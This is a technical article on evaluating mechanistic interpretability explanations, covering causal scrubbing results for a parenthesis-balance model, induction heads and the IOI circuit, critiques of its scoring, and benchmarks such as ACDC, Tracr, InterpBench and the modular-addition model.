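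| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check equal count, head 2.1 the horizon | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check for an opening parenthesis first | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adds instead where head 2.1 gets its information | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
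| The same, with a corrected formula for head 0.0's proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both additions together, with the corrected formula | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Model's answers shuffled among the sequences | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The correction in the sixth row reflects head 0.0's attention pattern. The head attends mostly to the current position and later ones, as the algorithm requires, but also a little to earlier ones. Including this raised the score by seven points.

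Scores usually fall as a hypothesis gets more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and small errors add up. Controls help show which details affect the score. When the team specified that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. When they replaced head 0.0's output on those paths with its value on a random sequence, it still recovered 84%. The difference was statistically significant, but the 88% score alone is little evidence that head 0.0 does what the team claimed.

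### What 72% means

The percentages come from a formula that places the scrubbed model's loss between the intact model's and a baseline:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − intact loss) / baseline loss

For the most detailed hypothesis, this is 1 − (1.22 − 0.0003) / 4.30, or 72%. The baseline of 4.30 is the loss after randomly shuffling the model's answers among the sequences. Redwood chose it because it corresponds to claiming that the model's answers are unrelated to its inputs.

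The shuffled model does far worse than someone who knows nothing, because its answers are right only about 61% of the time (0.26² + 0.74²) but it remains as confident as before. If the other 39% account for nearly all of the loss, their average loss is about 11, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000. The loss could hardly be higher unless the model were built to choose wrong answers, so almost any hypothesis looks good by comparison.

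After publication, the Redwood team pointed out a more awkward comparison. Someone who ignores the sequence and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

By the same formula, this constant guess recovers 87% of the loss, more than three of the six hypotheses in the table do. Two others, at 0.52 and 0.53, beat it by roughly one standard error. Only the 93% hypothesis is clearly better. If the baseline were the constant guess instead of the shuffled answers, the most detailed hypothesis would score −113%.

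The team acknowledged that the comparison should have been in the original table but thought the explanation was still meaningful. Scrubbing preserves the model's extreme confidence, so the scrubbed model incurs a large loss on each mistake, whereas the constant guess makes only moderate predictions. They expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess if its output were rescaled with one multiplier and one shift fitted to the data, but they didn't report trying this.

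The accuracies partly support them. Always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time, and the most detailed hypothesis gets 82%. If the scrubbed model kept its answers but gave each one a probability of 82%, its loss would be about 0.47, slightly better than 0.573. So the hypothesis does capture something about how the model works. But 82% is only 31% of the way from 74% to the model's near-perfect accuracy, which is much less impressive than 72%. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant's without very extensive justification.

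Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later regretted thinking he knew how to interpret its scores. In a comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, he described his position as "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he thought explanations with lower scores might be good enough to be useful or so incomplete as to be worthless. He proposed judging them by what they make possible, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Scores are easier to interpret when they compare two hypotheses about the same model on the same data, as when the parenthesis team went from 88% to 93%.

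### Wrong features and false hypotheses that pass

The 88% also shows a limit that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The equal-count test was the wrong description of heads 1.0 and 2.0, but it agrees with the right one on most sequences, so the mistake lowered the figure by only five points. Without the second experiment, the team would not have known that anything was missing.

Causal scrubbing can give a wrong hypothesis a high score. Suppose a head detects property X, but a researcher claims it detects Y. Each property holds for half of the inputs, and the two agree on 95% of them. Swapping in a random input changes X half the time. Swapping in an input that matches on Y changes X only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If the loss rises in proportion to the number of these changes, the wrong hypothesis recovers 81% of the loss, more than the most detailed parenthesis hypothesis did. If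 X and Y agree on every input in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't distinguish them.

The dataset also limits which claims the method can test. A hypothesis may be that only a certain pattern of names at certain positions matters, but if just one text in the dataset has that pattern, there is no other text to take activations from. Because the method requires exact agreement, it also can't replace an activation that encodes a continuous quantity with one that encodes nearly the same value. Redwood experimented with a generalised version that allows approximate matches but had not settled how it should work.

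Whether a hypothesis passes also depends on how specific it is. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) points out that a hypothesis with a single node for "sorts the list" passes no matter which sorting algorithm the model uses. A reader commented on the post that a hypothesis with a separate node for each step of one algorithm would fail if the model used another.

More seriously, a false hypothesis can score well because the swaps improve the model's performance. In an example from Redwood, a model has to guess a random-looking binary digit that it can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses and averages 0.5. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and gets 0. With equal numbers of each, it averages 0.25. Suppose a researcher wrongly claims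 that the model gives the right answer in hard rounds. Under this hypothesis, a hard round whose answer is 1 is interchangeable with an easy round in which the model guessed 1. Half the time, scrubbing therefore replaces "I don't know" with a guess that matches the right answer, which earns 10 points. The hard rounds now average 5 points and the easy ones 0.25, so the scrubbed model averages about 2.6, roughly ten times the real model's score.

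Errors can also cancel out in the average loss, as they can in a faithfulness score. Scheurer and colleagues found that this cancellation let false hypotheses recover the full loss. Comparing losses input by input would catch much of it, but the Redwood team preferred averages because otherwise an explanation would also have to account for random noise in the model's answers.

In the parenthesis experiments, one score improved slightly without the hypothesis earning it. When the team split the input to head 2.1 at each position into several terms and drew each from a different sequence, the hypothesis became more specific, yet its score rose from 77% to 84%. Some sequences pass the horizon test at a position but still carry evidence of imbalance there, and head 2.1 needs such evidence at only one of up to 40 positions to classify a sequence as unbalanced. Mixing terms from several sequences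 sometimes obscured this evidence. The team did not count the gain, because the same hypothesis also allows the terms to come from one sequence, which gives 77% again.

Chan and colleagues suggested using an adversary to catch such cases. The adversary tries to change the score as much as possible by adding detail to the hypothesis, which rules out some of the swaps. In the parenthesis case, it would require the terms to be drawn together. They had no general procedure for this, partly because two people may rewrite the model's computation in ways that have no common form.

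### The number of paths

The amount of computation is a separate problem. The two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to explain path patching has four paths, each with its own copy of the input, and every further layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so it has 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million, even if each layer counts as a single component. Splitting the layers into heads and the text into positions adds many more.

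Causal scrubbing takes all the unimportant inputs to a node from a single random input, so the algorithm branches only where the hypothesis makes a claim. A vague hypothesis about a large model therefore takes little compute to test. But researchers most want to check detailed explanations of deep models, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. When a reader asked about this in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing*, the reply was that Redwood knew of the problem and had tried several times to fix it. Jenner and colleagues suggested tracing only a small random part of the tree, but they didn't know whether the test would still be as strict.

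## What causal scrubbing found in induction heads and the IOI circuit

The parenthesis checker was a tiny model trained for one task. Redwood and one of the IOI paper's authors also applied causal scrubbing to the textbook mechanism for induction heads and the IOI circuit, two already published and widely cited accounts of how language models work. Both scored far below 100%.

### The induction-head experiment

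Redwood's team studied a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. They identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns on the phrase "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", and identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head in much the same way.

Induction helps with only some predictions, so they kept only those where the current token was on a list of tokens after which it tends to help. To build the list, they compared two simple ways of predicting whether token B follows token A. One uses p, the share of times B follows A in general. The other adjusts p for the text so far, where B has followed A m times and something else has followed it n times:

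log-odds of B = ln(p / (1 − p)) + β(m − n)

Suppose β is 2 and B follows A 1% of the time in general. If the text already contains "A B" twice, the adjusted probability is about 36%. If B followed A once and something else followed A once, the probability stays at 1%. Token A went on the list if the adjustment lowered the average loss by more than a small margin.

The filter depends only on the current token, so the data still included cases where induction gives the wrong answer. Even so, the filter favours the hypothesis, and the team reported that scores fall when every token is included. They expected other ways of choosing the token list to give similar results.

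The intact model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. Replacing the two induction heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The team reported every result as a share of this 0.053 gap, so 0% is as bad as losing the heads' contribution. This is a harder scale than the one for the parenthesis checker, where 0% corresponded to a model with its answers shuffled.

### The textbook mechanism in parts

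The textbook mechanism, which relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, makes three claims about what the induction heads read:

- **Queries** come straight from the current token.
- **Keys** come only from the previous-token head.
- **Values** come straight from the token the head attends to.

The team tested each claim by feeding an unrelated text into every path to the queries, keys or values that the claim treats as irrelevant. For the keys, they also made head 0.0 act as an ideal previous-token head, which passed on only the preceding token and took its attention weight on that token from the unrelated text.

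Scrubbing the claim about values recovered 90% of the gap, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%, a loss of about 0.194. The team wasn't very surprised, and some of the researchers behind the original induction-head paper guessed the figure roughly correctly when asked.

They then revised the hypothesis four times, and added a fifth revision in an appendix.

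| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treats three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
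| 5. Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way, which the induction heads can learn to account for. The first revision therefore lets the induction heads read what the first-layer heads write about the relevant token, but takes the attention weights from the unrelated text. This tests whether the average effect is enough.

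The second revision allows matches on more than one token. In "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head may attend more strongly to an earlier "ley" if both "D" and "urs" match. The team tried different numbers of tokens and found that three captured nearly all the effect.

Some first-layer heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. When the current token is "Democratic", head 0.2 attends to every "Democratic" so far. First-layer heads take only the tokens themselves as input, so attending to an earlier copy has the same effect as attending to the current one. But averaging over other texts spreads this attention out, so the scrubbed head outputs much less information about the token than the real one. The third revision avoids the problem by running heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and the previous-token head normally.

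This raised the score to 91%, but only by removing claims. The fourth revision is more specific about what the three copy-seeking heads do. It splits each head's output into an error term and what the head would write if it attended only to the current token, then takes the error term from the unrelated text. The team preferred this version despite its lower score of 86%, because it makes more mechanistic claims and so permits harsher interventions. *Causal Scrubbing* states the same general preference for specific explanations in its appendix, but leaves open how to measure specificity.

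The claim about the copy-seeking heads lowered the query score by only one point. Nearly all of the drop from 91% to 86% came from the keys, where the fourth revision again uses the previous-token head's attention from an unrelated text.

The fifth revision addresses this by sorting positions into typical and atypical. A position is atypical if the preceding token is "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks or apostrophes, or if the current token is a full stop or "to". The previous-token head's attention at a position can then be taken only from a text where that position is of the same kind. The team said this rule was clearly somewhat wrong, because the head does different things at different atypical positions, but it recovered three more points.

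### What the induction scores show

Each row's joint score is nearly the product of its separate scores, a pattern the team didn't comment on. In one row, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 36%, against a measured 35%, and the other five rows also match to within 1.5 points. Small errors in different parts of an explanation therefore compound. If the pattern held for a longer explanation, ten claims that each recovered 93% would together recover about 48%.

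The textbook account is incomplete rather than wrong, because every revision keeps the previous-token head and the match on the current token, and the score rises as the team adds other routes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their path-patching study of a similar model.

The 86% score is weaker evidence for the revised hypothesis than the 35% score is against the original. The team used each version's failures and score to guide the next, so some of the improvement may reflect quirks of the model's behaviour on this selected data. A clean check would score the final hypothesis once, on text not used in the search. The team described the exercise as mostly pedagogical and didn't present the final version as a full explanation.

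Causal scrubbing can also test claims about what information travels along each route, but only the fifth revision makes such a claim. The other hypotheses just list which routes matter, so their experiments are close to path patching, and a high score supports the list of routes more than any explanation of why the heads use them.

### Scrubbing the IOI circuit

Alexandre Variengien, an author of the IOI paper, later applied causal scrubbing to the paper's 26-head circuit as part of his work at Redwood and reported the result in a forum comment. Paths in the circuit received the original sentence, and all other paths received a sentence from the same template with different names.

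In the more permissive version, he left every MLP layer running on every path through the circuit, because Wang and colleagues had not studied the MLPs. Only the circuit's attention heads kept their normal input, separately for queries, keys and values, and only at the token positions shown in the paper's diagram.

The stricter version preserved only direct connections between heads inside the circuit. It still allowed the first MLP layer to process the names that the Name Mover Heads read. It placed few restrictions on the inputs to the circuit's early heads and none on the S-Inhibition Heads' queries.

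| Test | Logit difference | Share of the full model's | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's faithfulness test | about 3.10 | 87% | – |
| Scrubbing, all MLP layers allowed | 1.85 | 50% | 57 points |
| Scrubbing, direct connections only | 0.83 | 22% | 64 points |

Variengien also gave the standard deviations in logits, but listed 2.127 for both versions. That figure matches the 57 points but not the 64, so one of the numbers is probably a mistake.

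He called the measurements extremely noisy, whereas the intact model's standard deviation was only about 30% of its mean. He averaged over 100 prompts, so the standard error is only about 6 points, too small for noise to explain the gap between 87% and 50%. But the spread does matter for individual prompts. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about 19% of prompts in the permissive version and on more than a third in the strict one. The intact model does so on 0.7%.

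Variengien didn't know where the noise came from, but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small. The IOI team had also guessed that the mechanism varies between sentences. For example, if someone gives away a bone, "a dog" is a plausible continuation, so other parts of the model may interfere in a way they wouldn't if the gift were a kiss.

He offered two explanations for the lower scores: resampling does more damage than averaging in this setting, and causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the paper's test selected heads. The paper's test let the Name Mover Heads read the induction heads' output directly, through a connection that is not in the circuit and that causal scrubbing removes.

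The explanation about paths is uncertain. When Miller and colleagues replaced the values passing through every connection outside the IOI circuit with averages, the score rose above 100%, so restricting the connections doesn't lower the score by itself. The drop seems to depend on combining the restriction with resampled values, or on another difference between the set-ups, such as the separate copies of each component that causal scrubbing allows.

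In one respect, Variengien's test may have been too lenient. His replacement sentences came from the same template, so they presumably also repeated a name, and in the same position if the names were in the same order. This circuit relies more on the position of the repeated name than on which name it is, and the scrubbed paths could still have supplied that position. An early version of the IOI work had a similar problem. The team averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, so disabling the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have little effect.

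Variengien said he didn't really know how to interpret the percentages. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many more paths matter and can't be described succinctly. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation, though not enough to "strongly question the claims from the paper".

### Whether the test is too harsh

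Some readers thought causal scrubbing was too strict a standard for calling something a circuit. Buck Shlegeris, replying to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, had little sympathy for this objection. He suggested thinking of the method as a way to derive a particularly aggressive prediction from a hypothesis, that making all the permitted swaps at once won't change the model's average performance. If performance does change, he didn't see how the hypothesis could be true. He regretted calling the method a test of hypotheses, because a true prediction can also follow from a false hypothesis.

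His argument works well against a literal claim that nothing else matters, because replacing irrelevant parts with their values on another sentence does no harm, however many are replaced at once. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit, but a correct hypothesis should survive that too.

It works less well when researchers claim only to have found the main mechanism, as interpretability researchers usually do. Shlegeris himself made an exception for middling scores because he was unsure what they meant. Such scores are hard to interpret because small errors compound. A score of 50% on the IOI circuit could come from one badly wrong claim or from ten slightly wrong ones. Testing the queries, keys and values of each class of heads separately would help distinguish these cases, as it did for induction,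 but Variengien reported only joint scores.

The evidence suggests that the IOI circuit is incomplete rather than wrong. With the MLP layers allowed, the circuit's heads still produce half of the normal preference for the right name, and the paper's experiments with altered names and positions support the roles of the S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads. That share falls from 50% to 22% when most MLP paths lose their input, which suggests that much of what is missing runs through layers the paper left unexplained. A LessWrong reviewer who had helped with the paper's response to its referees also concluded that the circuit was probably incomplete.

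### False hypotheses that pass

For high scores, the more important error is accepting a false hypothesis. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (March 2023), Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on small artificial programs. It worked as expected at first. They wrote a program that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the loss rose as hypotheses got more of the additions wrong.

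They then constructed false hypotheses that pass. In one example, the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, but the model repeats the first digit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis is that it repeats the second digit. Scrubbing replaces the first digit at random, and the model is still right half the time, so the hypothesis passes.

In the other example, the model does better than chance. It adds up a list whose last entry is always 1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last entry. When scrubbing swaps the last entry at random, half of the swaps change nothing, a quarter reduce the error from 2 to 0, and a quarter raise it to 4. The average error stays at 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

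Both false hypotheses pass because scrubbing improves the model on some inputs and worsens it on others, and these effects cancel out. This can only happen if the model makes mistakes, since a perfect model has no room to improve. Language models constantly make mistakes when predicting ordinary text, so the induction scores could be affected. This problem is mainly a reason to doubt high scores. If a hypothesis is true, the swaps change nothing, so there are no effects to cancel out.

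In the comments, Shlegeris proposed using an adversary like the one Chan and colleagues had suggested, which forbids some swaps to make the result look as bad as possible. Scheurer and colleagues thought this would probably have avoided their main examples, if it meant looking at the worst loss instead of the average. Another commenter pointed out that forbidding swaps and looking at the worst loss are different procedures, and the examples show that the difference matters.

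In the binary example, the adversary can forbid swaps whenever the second digit is 1, where the model is always wrong and swaps can only reduce the error. The error then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which shows that the hypothesis is false. In the adding example, the average error stays at exactly 2 under any such restriction. The error after a swap is 2 plus the new last entry minus the old one, and within any group of interchangeable inputs, the new entries average the same as the old ones. Always swapping in the worst substitute, 1, does raise the average error, from 2 to 3.

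Other readers wanted to compare, input by input, the scrubbed model's outputs with the intact model's, which would catch both examples. The reply repeated Redwood's earlier point about random noise and added that researchers often want to know only why a model performs well on average. *Causal Scrubbing* relies on averages to handle neurons that represent several features at once. It splits the model's computation into clean terms, one per feature, plus an interference term, and draws the interference from other inputs. Each input then gets the wrong interference, but the average effect is the same, and the explanation passes if the model doesn't compensate for the interference.

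A critic answered that behaviour with no net effect on the test data can matter a great deal elsewhere. A leftover memorised rule might add harmless errors on one kind of text and ruin the model's performance on another. This objection seems right if the goal is to predict how a model will behave in new situations, as the method's defenders intended. Reporting both the average and the input-by-input figures would mostly address it.

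### Use after 2022

Few people seem to have applied the full method. In October 2026, LessWrong's *Causal Scrubbing* tag page listed seven posts, four of them from the original series. The others were Scheurer and colleagues' critique, a guide to faster patching by Joseph Miller, and a post on methods for estimating neural networks' behaviour. The list is only a rough guide, because authors don't always tag their posts and Variengien's results appeared in a comment.

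Researchers took up a simplified form of causal scrubbing that keeps the resampling but drops the claims about what information each part carries. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a search algorithm inspired by causal scrubbing that removes a connection if the resulting hypothesis isn't much worse by its criterion. ACDC considers only hypotheses in which each path either matters or doesn't. The paper calls causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because the number of paths grows exponentially, and suggests using ACDC for a coarse search and causal scrubbing for detailed checks afterwards. Miller and colleagues describe path patching as the same kind of simplification, and the version in the IOI paper as simpler still.

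One later study did use the method for claims about information. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) replaces a component's activation with one from an input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, and measures

recovered performance = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (intact loss − random loss)

Here the random loss is the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability. This is a reasonable zero point for a small model trained on one task, but the resulting scores can't be compared with Redwood's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the random loss would be about 10.8. Using this baseline, the textbook induction hypothesis would score 99.7% instead of 35%, and replacing the induction heads' outputs entirely would score 99.5%.

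The paper also claims that recovering most of the loss demonstrates that an activation corresponds to a particular variable, which is too strong because a variable that usually agrees with the right one can also recover most of the loss. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) interprets failure more carefully, treating a large rise in loss as a sign that the hypothesis is "incomplete or incorrect". This fits both the induction and the IOI results.

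In late 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* treated causal scrubbing as an ideal but tested its circuits with mean ablation. It argued that averaging might push a model into unusual states, but that this should usually lower a circuit's score, so a good score is unlikely to be an overestimate. The researchers also removed their circuits from the model and confirmed that performance collapsed.

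A replication through the Anthropic Fellows Program gives reason to doubt the general form of that defence. The researcher used the same kind of search to find circuits for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also meant something different in the isolated circuit than in the full model. The replication replaced activations with zeros, which had given smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, so it doesn't directly refute the original results. The researcher thought causal scrubbing was on the right track as a measure of faithfulness but possibly too strict.

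## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Variengien could not say whether a score of 50% meant the IOI circuit was half right, because nobody has an independent account of how GPT-2 small picks a name. If researchers know a model's mechanism in advance, they can check whether a test accepts the true explanation and rejects false ones. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary interpretability work to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object.

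Researchers can compile a program into a network's weights, train a network to contain a chosen circuit, or pick a task whose mathematics they can work out in full. The last option gives the weakest guarantee of knowing the mechanism, because the mathematics narrows down the plausible methods but doesn't show which one the network learned.

### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language modelled on what transformers can do. A RASP program can apply a function to each position separately, as an MLP layer does, or select some positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does. Miller and colleagues used a program that does both to compute the running proportion of "x" tokens. On "x a c x" it marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, then averages the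 marks up to and including each position, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

The compiler works out which values each variable can take and translates each step into an MLP or attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream. In the proportion model, the stream has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input embeddings, one holds the marks and one holds the running proportion. Anyone who applies an interpretability method to this model can compare the result with the program.

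A method can pass this check and still fail on ordinary models. Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so superposition never arises. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The proportion model needed only 6 entries instead of 14. A compressed sorting model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original used a separate direction for each possible target position, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the model. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

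### Scoring an automatic search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* used two compiled models to evaluate ACDC, its search algorithm. ACDC starts with the whole model as the circuit and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tries removing the incoming connections one at a time, replacing what each carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's rises by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

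Because ACDC tests each removal separately, small increases in divergence can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all be accepted, yet together they would raise it by 0.9. The order of the removals can also affect the result, as it did in one of the paper's experiments.

Conmy and colleagues scored each search by comparing the connections it kept with those in a reference circuit. At each threshold they calculated the share of the reference's connections that the search kept and the share of all other connections that it kept by mistake. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for a random one. The references were the published IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits and two compiled programs, one that computes the proportion of "x" and one that reverses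 a sequence.

ACDC had a larger area under the ROC curve than two older methods on IOI, greater-than and reversal. In one greater-than run, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. But the results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts and the metric. ACDC missed the IOI circuit's Negative Name Mover Heads when it used logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

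The hand-made references are uncertain. The IOI reference has 1,041 connections, and Conmy and colleagues thought such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones. A low score can therefore result from a bad search or a bad reference.

ACDC did badly on two compiled programs when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Miller and colleagues traced this to reference circuits that assumed zero ablation. Even when researchers know what a compiled model computes, they still have to decide which connections count as part of its circuit.

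Conmy and colleagues also applied the searches to "reset" versions of a model that had learned induction, a control that needs no reference circuit. All the methods found better circuits in the trained model, but the two older ones could also fit the reset versions in some settings, particularly with zero ablation. This suggests the older methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

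### Circuits trained into a model

In *InterpBench* (2024), a project from the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built more realistic models with known circuits. They started from interchange intervention training, a method from Geiger's group in which the researcher assigns parts of a network to each variable in a program. During training, the network and the program process the same input, but the chosen part and its variable take the values they would have on another input. The network is penalised if its output differs from the program's.

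This training doesn't constrain the parts of the model outside the circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the part assigned to compute it does so correctly. Two other parts could output x and −x, which cancel. Every swap made in training would give the right result, but replacing the output of either of these two parts with its value on another input would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the model's output when they swapped a part outside the circuit. Parts outside the circuit often affected the output without this penalty but had little effect with it.

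The benchmark has 86 models, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified, three-step IOI circuit. The models' weights are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than compiled weights are.

Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components it can mask. A randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). The five reference circuits in the original ACDC study had not shown a clear difference between the two methods. The simplest form of attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did not differ significantly from ACDC. The paper concludes that this version is as good as ACDC, which is too strong, because 16 models may be too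 few to detect a moderate difference.

The models had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every swap on the validation data. The small gradients may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods could work better on other models, which weakens the claim that a method that fails on these models will also fail on large language models.

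In these models, only the parts inside the circuit matter under resample and mean ablation, but some outside parts also matter under zero ablation. The extra penalty stops those parts from responding to the input, but they can still add a constant that the model relies on. Each model performs only one task, so the benchmark can't test whether a method can separate one circuit from many others.

### A hidden answer

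In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, published two small trained networks as part of his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. One sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, and the other was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of numbers. Casper kept the rule behind each network's training labels secret and challenged readers to recover it and explain how the network computed it. Unlike researchers who test a method on their own benchmark, readers did not know the answer beforehand.

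Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on the docstring circuit, and Marius Hobbhahn tackled both at an Alignment Jam hackathon and published their solutions that May. The image rule compared each image with a picture of a 1, which Casper had supplied as a clue, and with the negative of that picture. Images that strongly resembled either got one label, and those in between got the other, regardless of which digit they showed. Heimersheim added interventions and a causal scrubbing test after the hackathon.

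Casper kept the answer secret, which made the solution more convincing because the solvers couldn't adjust their account to match it. But he confirmed only the labelling rule. A network could compute that rule in several ways, so the evidence for the mechanism still came from the solvers' own tests.

### Modular addition

The best supported explanation of a whole trained network from this period is of a model that does modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised these pairs, then suddenly became accurate on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern called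 grokking.

They claim that the model turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a number a and a frequency k, the angle is 2πka/113. The model stores the sine and cosine of each input's angle, combines them with the usual trigonometric identities to get those of the sum, and gives each candidate answer c a logit that depends on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998, so that frequency alone barely separates neighbouring answers. The model uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score −1.97.

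There were several independent kinds of evidence. The embeddings had substantial strength at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, and the attention weights, neurons and logits were periodic too. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits was almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Along those directions, the predicted functions of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.

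Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the model with what the explanation says they compute.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Neurons restricted to the terms for a + b | 0.00000006 |
| Logits restricted to the five key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Neuron activations restricted to the ten output directions | 0.00000012 |
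| Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so without those directions the model does worse than chance. This is stronger evidence than most circuit tests provide, because the replacements follow a formula for what each part computes, and Nanda and colleagues could check the model on every possible input. The improvements also mean the explanation describes a slightly cleaner model than the real one, although all the differences are below a millionth.

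Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training, measuring the loss with only the key frequencies and, separately, with those frequencies removed. These measurements showed that the mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came while the model was discarding what it had memorised.

Knowing how one network does addition isn't enough to know how another does it. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same algorithm in a different type of network and supported the finding with interventions on the weights. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in earlier work, changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

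### Two explanations of group multiplication

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the angle account to groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group, because doing two shuffles in a row has the same effect as doing some third shuffle. They trained small networks to output the third shuffle given the first two.

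A group's operations can be written as matrices, so that combining two operations means multiplying their matrices. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs, a and b, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for a candidate answer c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, whose diagonal has the largest possible sum. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues supported this account with evidence from the logits, weights and ablations.

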